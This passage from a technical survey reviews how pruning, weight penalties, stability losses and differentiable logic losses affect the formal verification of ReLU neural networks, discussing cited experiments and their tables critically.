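| Penalize weight size | Fewer if weights reach zero | Fewer if neurons become stable | Narrower |
| Push weights toward one sign | Unchanged | No direct effect | Unchanged if the weights keep their size |

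Removing weights leaves every ReLU in place unless a neuron loses all its incoming weights, in which case its output is constant. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) multiply this constant by each outgoing weight, add the results to the next layer's biases, and delete the neuron. This doesn't change the function the network computes, and the optimization problem has one fewer binary variable.

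Setting a weight to zero narrows the neuron's interval but can also shift it. Take ẑ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, where both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then ẑ lies between −0.8 and −0.2, so the neuron is stable. Removing the smaller weight leaves 2x₁ − 1, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is narrower, but the neuron is now unstable. Removing a weight can't make a stable neuron unstable if the removed input's range includes zero, because the new interval then lies inside the old one.

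An ℓ1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an ℓ2 penalty, a common choice, adds up their squares. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, has much the same effect as an ℓ2 penalty. An ℓ1 penalty limits interval width more directly, because interval widths depend on absolute values. For example, a neuron with 784 weights of 1/28 has the same sum of squares as a neuron with a single weight of 1, but its interval is 28 times as wide.

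A Lipschitz penalty limits a network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than L·ε, so a class that leads by more than 2L·ε keeps its lead throughout the box. Lowering L while preserving the lead makes the network more robust, so the penalty can change how the network behaves as well as how easy it is to verify.

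### Removing weights compared with removing neurons

In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues compared the two kinds of pruning on fully connected classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The smaller network had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, and the larger one had 128, 64 and 32. Both used batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's input sum and then multiplies it by a learned factor γ.

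Guidotti and colleagues removed neurons by penalizing the absolute values of the γ factors during training, deleting the neurons with the smallest factors and retraining the rest. They removed weights by training normally, setting the smallest weights to zero and retraining. They then ran three verifiers with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 600 seconds per problem. The verifiers were Marabou, MIPVerify (the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues) and ERAN, which combines approximate bounds with a mixed-integer solver. The table shows how many MNIST problems each verifier solved at the strongest pruning level.

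| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Larger, unpruned | 224 | 110,912 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights removed | 224 | 11,091 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons removed | 44 | 19,256 | 18 | 14 | 19 |

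All three tools solved more problems on the networks with neurons removed than on those with weights removed, even though the first group kept nearly twice as many weights. The number of neurons also explains the results across the two sizes. After losing half its neurons, the larger network still had 111, about as many as the unpruned smaller one, and the three tools together solved only one problem on it.

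With the strongest penalty on γ, ERAN solved all 20 problems on both networks even before any neurons were deleted. Guidotti and colleagues attribute this to the penalty having already cut some ReLUs off from the rest of the network, so the solver could drop them. In the solver's logs, these networks had less than a quarter as many integer variables as the weight-pruned ones.

Approximate verification depends more on the number of weights. When Guidotti and colleagues ran ERAN without its exact solver on the smaller MNIST network, the mean time fell from 2.12 seconds to 0.23 after weight pruning and to 0.40 after neuron pruning. They conclude that weight pruning helps this version of ERAN more than neuron pruning does. Weight pruning gave the shorter time in all six comparisons on MNIST, but neuron pruning did in four of the six on Fashion-MNIST.

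These counts are weak evidence about robustness, because a solved problem can end in a proof or a counterexample. For the images in ten of Marabou's 19 problems, an attack had already found a counterexample on every version of the network, so no proof was possible. Results from a simple gradient attack also suggest that neuron pruning made the MNIST networks less robust. The smaller network's survival rate under this attack fell from 32.2 to 17.0 percent, and its test accuracy fell from 98.2 to 95.1 percent. With weight pruning, its accuracy didn't change and its survival rate rose slightly, to 34.6 percent.

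### Pruning networks trained for robustness

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, pruned networks that had already had some form of robust training. Their simplest method, iterative magnitude pruning, has four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Set the smallest 20 percent of the remaining weights to zero.
3. Return the other weights to their initial values.
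4. Train again, and repeat the cycle up to 16 times.

After 16 rounds, about 3 percent of the weights remain. Li and colleagues checked 200 images per network with β-CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, and allowed 300 seconds for each image. The table compares the unpruned network with the pruned version that had the highest share of images proved. The perturbation size ε is 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 2/255 for the other two datasets.

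| Training | Data | Test accuracy | Survived attack | Proved share | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 → 80.2% | 81.2 → 75.3% | 1.5 → 39.0% | 298 → 86 |
| Adversarial | SVHN | 94.8 → 92.3% | 89.2 → 84.4% | 2.0 → 31.0% | 294 → 188 |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 82.4 → 62.2% | 68.6 → 55.4% | 1.5 → 23.5% | 279 → 135 |
| Certified | Fashion-MNIST | 77.2 → 78.1% | not given | 68.8 → 73.5% | 7.2 → 7.2 |
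| Certified | SVHN | 76.3 → 82.0% | not given | 62.0 → 67.3% | 6.7 → 6.7 |
| Certified | CIFAR-10 | 54.1 → 61.0% | not given | 43.0 → 50.1% | 6.7 → 6.7 |

After adversarial training, pruning seems to help by making the networks easier to verify. The mean verification times for the unpruned networks are close to the 300-second limit, so the verifier must have run out of time on most images. Pruning made many more proofs possible, although accuracy and attack survival both fell. On CIFAR-10, the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 68.6 percent for the unpruned network and from 23.5 to 55.4 percent for the pruned one.

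Certified training gives the opposite result. The mean time was about 7 seconds, so at most 2.4 percent of images can have used the full 300 seconds. If the verifier left no other images undecided, the unpruned CIFAR-10 network's true rate was at most about 45 percent, and the pruned network's was at least 50.1 percent. The same reasoning shows a real gain on the other two datasets. Pruning appears to have made these networks more robust on the tested images, and their ordinary accuracy also rose.

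The size of the gain is probably too high, though. Li and colleagues verified every network produced during pruning and reported the best one, so each pruned result is the highest of up to 16, chosen on the same 200 images. The unpruned network had no such choice of versions. (The certified results are averages over five random seeds, while the adversarial ones come from a single run.)

After adversarial training, removing whole channels from the convolutional layers gave the highest proved share on CIFAR-10, 26.0 percent, and the shortest mean time, 73 seconds. This fits Guidotti and colleagues' finding that exact verifiers benefit most from networks with fewer neurons.

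### NRS Loss

Li and colleagues also adapted RS Loss to networks with batch normalization. In such a network, training can lower RS Loss by shrinking the factor γ, which scales down a neuron's whole input range without making it stable. RS Loss also interferes with the learning of γ, which these networks need in order to train well. Normalized RS Loss, or NRS Loss, divides the product of the bounds by γ²:

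−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²)

During training, the gradient of this penalty does not pass to γ. For a neuron with limits of −0.1 and 0.1 and γ = 0.1, RS Loss is −0.757, but NRS Loss is −tanh(1 − 1) = 0, the same as for a neuron with limits of −1 and 1 and γ = 1.

The correction also restores some of the gradient for wide intervals if γ is large. With limits of −2 and 2, the slope of RS Loss with respect to l·u is only about 0.01, while the slope of NRS Loss with γ = 2 is 0.25. Li and colleagues also interpret γ as a measure of a channel's importance, which would mean that NRS Loss penalizes instability most in the least important channels.

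After certified training, adding NRS Loss to magnitude pruning raised the proved share by another 0.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 on SVHN and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary RS Loss lowered the share on all three, by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10, even though it produced a lower instability score (the product −l·u) than NRS Loss did. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the runs with either stability penalty used no weight decay and the others used a small amount.

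### Choosing the zeros by linear programming

Magnitude pruning assumes that small weights matter little. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, instead search for a sparse network that behaves like the original on a set of validation examples. They start with a trained network and process one layer at a time. Ideally they would minimize the number of nonzero weights and biases in the layer, but that problem is too hard, so they minimize the sum of their absolute values. The new values must meet these conditions on every validation example:

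- Each neuron in the layer has nearly the same output as before, within a tolerance that can be zero.
- Each ReLU in this and later layers stays in the state the procedure prescribes for that example, active or inactive.
- The correct class still has the highest score, by at least a fixed margin.

Fixing the ReLU states turns the problem into a linear program. The method then keeps the new weights and moves on to the next layer. For the MNIST networks in the main comparison, this took between 40 and 618 seconds.

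The conditions apply to the validation examples themselves, not to boxes around them, so the "hard robustness guarantees" in the paper's full title cover only the margin at those points. A verifier still has to establish that perturbed images keep their class.

The method can still remove many weights. With zero tolerance, 200 validation images impose only 200 conditions on each first-layer neuron, which has 785 adjustable values (784 weights and a bias). A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more nonzero values than conditions, so about three quarters of the values can be zero. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, so removing their weights barely changes the network's outputs on real images, but it stops an attacker from exploiting those pixels.

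Baninajjar and colleagues measured *verification-friendliness* by counting the test examples that a tool could prove robust. They used two approximate tools, ERAN without exact solving and their own SafeDeep. For a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the share of examples ERAN could prove robust rose from 13.5 to 74.5 percent at a perturbation of 0.02, and from 0.5 to 38 percent at 0.03. The "76 times" in the paper's abstract refers to the increase at 0.03, from one image to 76.

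Baninajjar and colleagues report that their networks were up to 46 times more verification-friendly than magnitude-pruned ones on MNIST, 19 times on recordings of epileptic seizures and 27 times on recordings of irregular heartbeats. These are also ratios of proved examples at the most favorable settings, so they can be large when the comparison network has almost no proofs. They don't mean that verification was 46 times faster. On the seizure data, magnitude pruning set 40 to 50 percent of the values to zero, and the optimized networks were about 40 percent sparser. When the researchers pruned by magnitude to a similar sparsity, mean accuracy fell to 68.4 percent, against 82.5 percent for their method.

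ERAN and SafeDeep either prove robustness or fail to, so their results can't separate true robustness from easier checking, but an additional test with Marabou can. The test used the smallest MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and checked whether the network could be made to assign each of 200 images to each of the nine wrong classes. This gave 1,800 problems, each with a 600-second limit.

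| Network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Unrefuted share | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 805 | 954 | 55.3% | 4.1% |
| Optimized | 1,237 | 275 | 288 | 84.7% | 81.1% |

The original network satisfied at most 55.3 percent of these specifications and the optimized one at least 68.7 percent, so the true satisfaction rate rose by at least 13 percentage points. On 269 problems, Marabou found a counterexample for the original network and a proof for the optimized one, so the two networks must behave differently on those problems.

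The other 927 new proofs came from problems that had timed out on the original network. Some of those specifications may have held all along, and others may have become true through the optimization, so the experiment doesn't show how many proofs in this larger group came from easier checking. It covers only one small network, because Marabou timed out on more than 75 percent of problems for the larger ones.

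### How much pruning helps

Pruning more weights doesn't always lead to more proofs. In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in satellite images of Mars. They removed between 10 and 80 percent of the weights in the convolutional layers, smallest first, and retrained each network until its test accuracy reached 99.4 percent on MNIST or 84 percent on the Mars images. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with a five-minute limit per image. The table gives the mean percentage of images proved robust and its standard deviation across each set of ten networks.

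| Weights removed | MNIST, ε = 0.006 | MNIST, ε = 0.007 | Mars, ε = 0.0003 | Mars, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 77.6 ± 7.4 | 36.5 ± 12.8 |
| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 60% | 75.5 ± 18.6 | 44.2 ± 27.2 | 80.1 ± 4.7 | 38.9 ± 13.0 |
| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
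| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best pruning ratio is 40 to 50 percent for MNIST and 70 to 80 percent for the Mars images. Their abstract gives 70 to 90 percent for Mars, but they tested nothing above 80. They suggest that fewer connections simplify the verifier's search, and leave explaining the difference between the two datasets to future work.

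The evidence for these optimal ratios is weak. On MNIST at ε = 0.007, removing 40 percent of the weights raised the mean by 5.4 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 12 points if we treat the two groups as independent. The gain of 4.8 points on Mars images at the smallest radius is clearer, with a standard error of about 2, although it comes from the best of eight ratios. At the largest radius on Mars images, pruning didn't help. The harm from heavy pruning on MNIST is much better established. Removing 80 percent of the weights lowered the mean by 37.7 points, nearly four standard errors.

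Le and Cao report only proofs, so that fall could come from less robustness, more timeouts or both. When a heavily pruned network is retrained, its remaining weights may grow to recover accuracy, which would widen the intervals again. Weight sizes would be a simple check on this explanation, but Le and Cao don't report them.

Lastruccio and colleagues found that pruning helped more consistently when networks replace demanding calculations inside optimization problems. Across more than 1,000 networks, pruning made these problems 10 to 10,000 times faster to solve, with a moderate loss of accuracy. They attribute the speedup to smaller problems, fewer integer variables and tighter bounds. The bounds tightened steadily with more pruning, and the effect built up from layer to layer, so deep, narrow networks benefited most. As in Tsay's experiments, there are no shares of proved or refuted cases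 to compare.

### Weights of the same sign

Interval arithmetic becomes inaccurate when neurons share inputs, because their effects may partly cancel. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *T4V*, tried to prevent this by giving all the weights in a layer the same sign. They proved that, without the ReLUs, applying interval arithmetic layer by layer then gives the same result as applying it to the product of all the weight matrices, so no extra error builds up between layers.

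In their example, two inputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 3x₂. The output is five times the first neuron minus three times the second, which simplifies to −4x₁ − 4x₂. Its true range is −0.08 to 0.08, but layer-by-layer interval arithmetic gives −0.28 to 0.28 because it doesn't account for the cancellation.

Changing the minus to a plus removes the slack, but it doesn't narrow the computed interval. The output becomes 14x₁ + 14x₂, whose true range is −0.28 to 0.28. In a network without ReLUs, interval widths depend only on the absolute values of the weights, so changing signs alone can't reduce them. The slack disappears in this example because the true range has widened, which doesn't help prove that the output stays within a limit.

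A strict version of the rule would also limit what a network can do, because if every weight is positive, making a pixel brighter can never lower any score. Mixed signs would still return at the last step, where the robustness specification subtracts one score from another.

Lin and colleagues therefore used a softer penalty, with a coefficient of 0.9 on the size of the negative weights and 0.1 on the size of the positive ones. This drives the negative weights almost to zero and also shrinks the positive ones, so any speedup could come from smaller or nearly absent weights instead of matching signs. The experiments can't separate these explanations because they compare the penalty with no penalty, but not with ordinary weight decay.

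They tested the networks with Fast-and-Complete, a verifier that uses branching, and defined *verifiability* as the share of correctly classified images on which it finished in time, with either a proof or a refutation. With a 60-second limit, this share reached about 90 percent for MNIST networks with two hidden layers. In networks trained only for accuracy, survival under PGD also rose, so some of them may have become more robust. When Lin and colleagues added the penalty to networks already trained against interval bounds, verifiability on MNIST still rose, but accuracy and survival under attack fell somewhat.

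### Weight decay and verification time

Few studies have measured how a weight penalty alone affects a verifier's running time. The clearest measurements come from control systems. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained small networks to identify the states from which a controller can keep a system safe indefinitely, for tasks such as balancing a pole or steering a robot around an obstacle. The verifier had to prove that every state the network marks as safe meets the safety limits and leads to another state marked as safe.

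Whenever the verifier found a counterexample, training continued on it. The times below are for the verifier's final run, which proved the specification. They cover networks trained with no penalty, with weight decay, with SNR (a penalty meant to make networks robust to disturbances), and with Yang and colleagues' own method, activation pattern alignment (APA). APA penalizes neurons that switch on or off between nearby states, much like Liu and colleagues' neuron consistency method.

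| Task | No penalty (s) | Weight decay (s) | SNR (s) | APA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 30.0 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,597.5 | 12.4 | 393.3 | 11.6 |
| Lane keeping | 202.4 | 8.0 | 1,540.9 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | over limit | 141.0 | over limit | 2.9 |
| Cart and pole | over limit | 133.2 | 1,009.1 | 171.5 |
| Point mass | 1,216.6 | 61.2 | over limit | 48.2 |
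| Robot arm | 178.3 | 7.0 | 1,071.8 | 5.5 |
| Robot dog | over limit | 1,043.9 | over limit | 311.9 |

Weight decay shortened the final proof by a factor of between 10 and 209 on the six tasks that also finished without a penalty. On the other three, it made the difference between success and failure within the limits on training. (The limit was two hours for fine-tuning, except that SNR on the robot dog reached a limit on training steps.)

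All the times in the table are for networks that satisfy their specifications, so a higher satisfaction rate can't explain the speedups. But the speedups may not come entirely from network structure that is easier to verify. The networks can mark different sets of states as safe, and a smaller set may be easier to verify. Yang and colleagues found that APA produced larger safe sets than weight decay, so some of weight decay's speedup may come from marking fewer states as safe. The table also gives only one time per task and method, so it doesn't show how much the times vary by chance.

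Yang and colleagues explain the speedups by the number of linear pieces in each network, which they estimated by counting distinct on-off patterns at a million sampled states. Verification time rose roughly in proportion to this number. Weight decay reduced the number of pieces in the networks that mark safe states, but increased it in the networks that model how the system moves.

Other evidence is less direct. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 MNIST networks with ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalties of different strengths and then pruned them. Stronger penalties and heavier pruning both shortened the time to compute bounds on the neurons, especially exact bounds. But the experiment included no networks trained without a penalty, and it didn't compare penalty strengths on the verification problem itself.

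An ℓ1 penalty creates zero weights and, as Xiao and colleagues found, also makes more neurons stable. Consistent with this, *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) reports that networks trained with an ℓ1 penalty contain stable neurons that a program can remove without changing the network's function, even at penalty strengths that improve accuracy. The penalty may create few zeros. In one network in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), it raised the share of zero weights only from 0.3 to 4 percent.

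Tsay points out that ordinary weight penalties can make the solver's problem easier but don't directly target what makes it hard. Direct timings of Lipschitz penalties are even harder to find. A penalty meant for robustness won't necessarily help. SNR shortened the final proof in the three comparisons that are easiest to interpret, but it made the proof five to eight times as long on lane keeping and the robot arm, and pushed the point mass task over the time limit.

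## How a logic loss can itself make a network easier to verify, and how it combines with regularizers

Stabilizers, pruning and weight penalties change a network's neurons and weights directly. A logic loss depends only on the network's outputs, but it can still raise the proved share in three ways:

- The network satisfies the specification on more inputs.
- The network satisfies the specification by a wider margin, so looser bounds are enough for a proof.
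- Training happens to leave the network with fewer unstable neurons, smaller weights or less bound slack.

Only the first of these raises the true satisfaction rate.

### Proofs from a wider margin

Suppose the specification requires y_c − y_i ≥ 0. The margin is the smallest value this difference takes in the box, and the verifier's lower limit is the margin minus the bound slack.

| Network | Margin | Bound slack | Computed limit | Result |
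|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | must branch |
| Wider margin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | proved |
| Less slack | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | proved |
| Original, with all scores multiplied by 10 | 3 | 5 | −2 | must branch |

The networks in the first two rows can have the same unstable neurons. The verifier has to branch on the first network because its margin of 0.3 is less than the slack, but it can skip branching on the second because its margin of 0.8 is more than the slack. The margin has to grow relative to the slack. In the last row, multiplying every score by ten enlarges both, so the proof still fails.

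A wider margin changes the network's behavior, but a paper shouldn't count it as more specifications satisfied. The specification held in all four rows, so the true satisfaction rate at this radius is the same. If the score difference changes by at most 20 for each unit of change in the pixels, an extra margin of 0.5 keeps the specification true for another 0.025 of radius. A wider margin also protects against rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most verifiers reason about real numbers while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, and that researchers have found floating-point counterexamples to properties that such verifiers had proved. A margin larger than the accumulated rounding error rules these out.

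A larger margin does not always make a network more robust. Strong classification robustness, a specification in the 2026 experiments of Flinkow and colleagues, requires the correct class's score to stay above a fixed threshold, 0.7 for MNIST. Adding 10 to all ten scores raises this margin by 10 without changing the slack, any classification, or the usual prediction loss, cross-entropy, which depends only on differences between scores. A network could therefore satisfy this specification by a wide margin, with an easy proof, and still change its answer inside the box.

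### How worst-case training shrinks weights

A logic loss can also affect the weights, because training evaluates it at the worst point that PGD finds in the box. Xiao and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Let w be the weights that produce the difference y_c − y_i, and let m be the value of this difference at the center of the box. Each input can move by ε in whichever direction lowers the difference, so the worst value is

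m − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Ordinary training tries to raise m. Worst-case training tries to raise m − ε‖w‖₁, so it also penalizes the absolute size of the weights, and the penalty grows with the radius. An ℓ1 penalty does the same and tends to set weights to zero.

Xiao and colleagues call the two equivalent, which is slightly too strong. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty acts on every weight throughout training. Here the penalty is part of the loss, so it stops acting when the loss stops changing. DL2, for example, turns the specification into max(ε‖w‖₁ − m, 0). With m = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₁ = 4, the loss is 0.1. If training reduces ‖w‖₁ to 3 without changing m, the loss reaches zero and the weights stop shrinking. The remaining margin, m − ε‖w‖₁, is then exactly zero. Without the cutoff at zero, the loss would be ε‖w‖₁ − m and would keep falling as the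 weights shrank further.

A linear model has no ReLUs to make verification difficult, so the argument matters only if it carries over to deeper networks, which it does in part. Wherever no neuron switches state, a ReLU network is linear, and its overall weights are products of the weights in its layers. Worst-case training penalizes these overall weights. But interval bounds depend on the absolute values of the weights in each layer, so they can stay loose when large weights in different parts of the network cancel and leave the overall weights small.

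Worst-case training encourages small weights but doesn't guarantee small slack. In an extreme example, a network computes 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x) with two separate neurons. Its output is always zero, so worst-case training has nothing to correct. But for x between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation treats the neurons separately, so at x = 0 it allows the first to output 0.5 and the second 0, which gives an upper limit of 50.

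### Does adversarial training make networks easier to verify?

The same argument applies to adversarial training, which also searches the box for bad inputs. Two of the main papers on stability disagree about whether it makes networks easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues say that adversarial training alone does so by making weights sparser, but not by enough for efficient exact verification. Liu and colleagues say that it typically makes networks more robust but not easier to verify.

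Xiao and colleagues did not test their claim directly. They observed many sparse layers in adversarially trained networks but gave no verification results for an ordinarily trained one. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in an appendix, and the results contradict their own statement. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks trained and checked at ε = 2/255. Madry training is adversarial training with PGD.

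| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Proved share | Survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (small) | Ordinary | 77.6% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| | Madry | 69.6% | 50.8% | 39.5% | 54.3% |
| C2 (medium) | Ordinary | 80.6% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| | Madry | 74.4% | 39.4% | 28.5% | 58.8% |
| C3 (large) | Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| | Madry | 77.8% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 60.1% |

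Much of the gain in proofs on C1 must come from the network being more robust. The ordinary network survived PGD on only 10 percent of images, so no verifier could prove it robust on more, while the adversarially trained network was proved robust on 39.5 percent. Two results suggest that training also made the network easier to verify. The share of stable neurons rose almost tenfold, and on problems where the verifier found no counterexample, its mean time fell from 178 seconds, just under the 180-second limit, to 64 seconds.

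Network size explains part of the disagreement. Adversarial training stabilized some neurons even in C3, but more than 50,000 of that network's about 62,000 ReLUs were still unstable, and the verifier completed two of 200 proofs. Anyone who looked only at proofs for large networks would conclude that adversarial training doesn't help.

The radius matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues also trained a C1 network with the Madry method for ε = 8/255 and checked it at four radii.

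| Radius | Stable neurons | Proved share | Survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.2% | 49.0% | 53.8% |
| 4/255 | 40.0% | 17.0% | 44.5% |
| 6/255 | 15.9% | 2.5% | 35.5% |
| 8/255 | 5.8% | 0.5% | 27.4% |

At the smallest radius, the verifier proved nearly as many images robust as survived the attack. At the largest, it proved almost none robust, although more than a quarter still survived the attack. Training at a larger radius also seems to make more neurons stable. Measured at 2/255, 76 percent of this network's neurons were stable, compared with 51 percent for the C1 network, which was trained at 2/255. We would expect this from the term ε‖w‖₁, though the two networks also differ in how long they trained and where they started.

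Xiao and colleagues may have found adversarial training insufficient because of the verifier they used. With an hour per image, it proved 19 percent of images robust at ε = 0.1 for an adversarially trained MNIST network. Liu and colleagues trained a network with the same layer sizes, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 percent at the same radius within two minutes per image. But they trained their network for ε = 0.3, which may also explain part of the difference.

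Adversarial training seems to make small networks easier to verify at small radii, and the benefit shrinks as the network or the radius grows. This matters for logic losses because the baseline networks in Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments had neither a logic loss nor adversarial training. Comparing them with the logic-trained networks therefore measures the combined effect of the formula and the worst-case search. If the search alone stabilizes neurons, that benefit will be mistaken for an effect of the logic.

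### What happens once the formula holds

Researchers call the repeated cycle of training and verifying a network *continuous verification*. In *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) asked how the choice of logic affects this cycle. One important difference between logics is how the loss behaves after the network satisfies the formula.

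DL2's loss is zero wherever the formula holds, so it gives no gradient for widening the margin. In fuzzy logics, which give each formula a truth value between 0 and 1, a comparison that holds likewise has value 1 and gradient zero. A network can therefore satisfy the formula by only a tiny margin at the points PGD finds, and a verifier whose bounds are even slightly loose will then have to branch.

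Two other logics use negative values for satisfied formulas, so the loss can keep falling. One is an adaptation of signal temporal logic (STL), a language originally meant for properties that unfold over time. The other is Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow and colleagues propose. QLL translates a ≥ b to b − a, with no cutoff at zero. It translates "A and B" to

(1/p)·log(e^(p·A) + e^(p·B))

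where A and B now stand for the losses of the two parts. This is a smooth version of the larger of the two, and it gets closer to the true maximum as p grows. Suppose both parts hold, with losses of −0.5 and −2, and p = 5. DL2 gives no gradient. QLL puts more than 99.9 percent of its gradient on the part with loss −0.5, which has the smaller margin. Raising the smallest margin is exactly what helps a verifier.

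For ordinary classification robustness, QLL gives a familiar result. The specification requires y_c to be at least as large as each of the ten scores, including y_c itself, so the loss is

(1/p)·log(sum over i of e^(p·(y_i − y_c)))

With p = 1, this is exactly cross-entropy. With p = 5, the value in Flinkow and colleagues' main experiments, it is one fifth of the cross-entropy computed after multiplying the scores by five. So for this specification, training with QLL is close to adversarial training with an ordinary prediction loss added, and the evidence about adversarial training applies almost directly.

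The formula also shows that the gradient can become very small without reaching zero. The gradient with respect to y_c is 5.7 percent of its largest possible size if the nine wrong classes all trail the correct one by 1, and 0.04 percent if they trail by 2. The weighting scheme partly makes up for this, because it always rescales the logic gradient to half the length of the prediction gradient. It also enlarges DL2's gradient when only a few images in a batch violate the formula, but if none do, that gradient is zero and rescaling has no effect.

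Strong classification robustness gives the clearest comparison because it contains no "and" or "or", so the three logics differ only in DL2's cutoff at zero. QLL and STL had much higher proved shares than DL2 (93.4 against 24.2 percent on MNIST). Flinkow and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradients don't vanish and the range of the loss matches that of cross-entropy better. Another possible reason is that training raised all the scores together. Without the cutoff, raising y_c lowers the loss at every image, and adding the same amount to every score leaves cross-entropy unchanged. Checking the average score of the wrong classes would show whether this happened.

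The explanation is less clear for formulas with connectives. Flinkow and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effect of the loss's range from that of the smooth connectives, and that they can't fully explain QLL's results.

### Are smoother functions simpler to verify?

Some specifications require the network's output to change little. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST so that no output would change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changed by up to 0.3. They tested the property on random points within that range and on points found by PGD.

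| Measure | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Held at random points | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Survived PGD | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

Both logic losses made the network much smoother, at least as measured by the attack. Fuzzy logic lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for DL2, and did no better under attack. The experiment didn't include a verifier or a count of unstable neurons, so it doesn't show whether either network became easier to verify.

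There is reason to expect that training for smoothness makes a network somewhat easier to verify. The smoothest network has a constant output, and the simplest way to get one is to set all the weights to zero, which leaves the verifier nothing to branch on. A network that moves partway toward this may have smaller weights and fewer active neurons. The loss of accuracy is consistent with such a change, but poor optimization could also explain it.

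A second experiment in the same paper shows how strongly a specification can favor trivial networks. Flinkow and colleagues trained a controller for a gliding drone, which takes six measurements and outputs the position of the drone's center of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. They trained separate networks for four properties:

- Far above the desired path, the output must be at least 0.187.
- Close to the path and at a suitable angle, it must be between 0.184 and 0.19.
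- Just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly, it must be at most 0.187.
- Close to the path, it must not change by more than 0.3 times the change in the input.

A controller that always outputs 0.187 satisfies all four and would be extremely easy to verify, but it would be useless for flying the drone. The prediction loss is the only part of the objective that discourages this solution.

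For the property that limits how fast the output changes, survival under attack rose from zero to 71.9 percent with DL2 and 93.8 percent with fuzzy logic. The typical prediction error also rose, from 3 percent of the output range to 15 percent with DL2 and 18 percent with fuzzy logic. These networks may well be simpler, but if so, partly because they do the original task less well.

A smooth network can still be hard to verify, as the example of the two canceling neurons shows, and the robustness penalty in Yang and colleagues' experiments lengthened some proofs. A flat output also helps satisfy some specifications more than others. Classification robustness requires the correct class for each image, so a constant network would satisfy it on only about a tenth of MNIST images.

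### Adding a stability or sparsity penalty

Because a logic loss affects structure only indirectly, an obvious next step is to add a term that targets it. The objective would then be

prediction loss + λ · worst-case logic loss + μ · structural penalty

where the structural penalty could be RS Loss, neuron consistency or the sum of absolute weights. A limited literature search found no experiment that combines a logic loss for general formulas with a stability or sparsity term. The nearest match was *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which concerns networks for power systems. It describes setting a share of the weights to zero, retraining, and repeating until the network is sparse enough, with slightly larger networks to preserve accuracy. It also suggests pruning ReLUs, but not a logic loss.

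For classification robustness, however, earlier experiments come close to testing a logic loss combined with regularizers. Xiao and colleagues added an ℓ1 penalty, pruning and RS Loss to adversarial training, whose worst-case cross-entropy is the QLL loss with p = 1. Their results, including the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, are the best available guide to what the combination might do. The search found no comparable experiments for specifications such as the one about dice.

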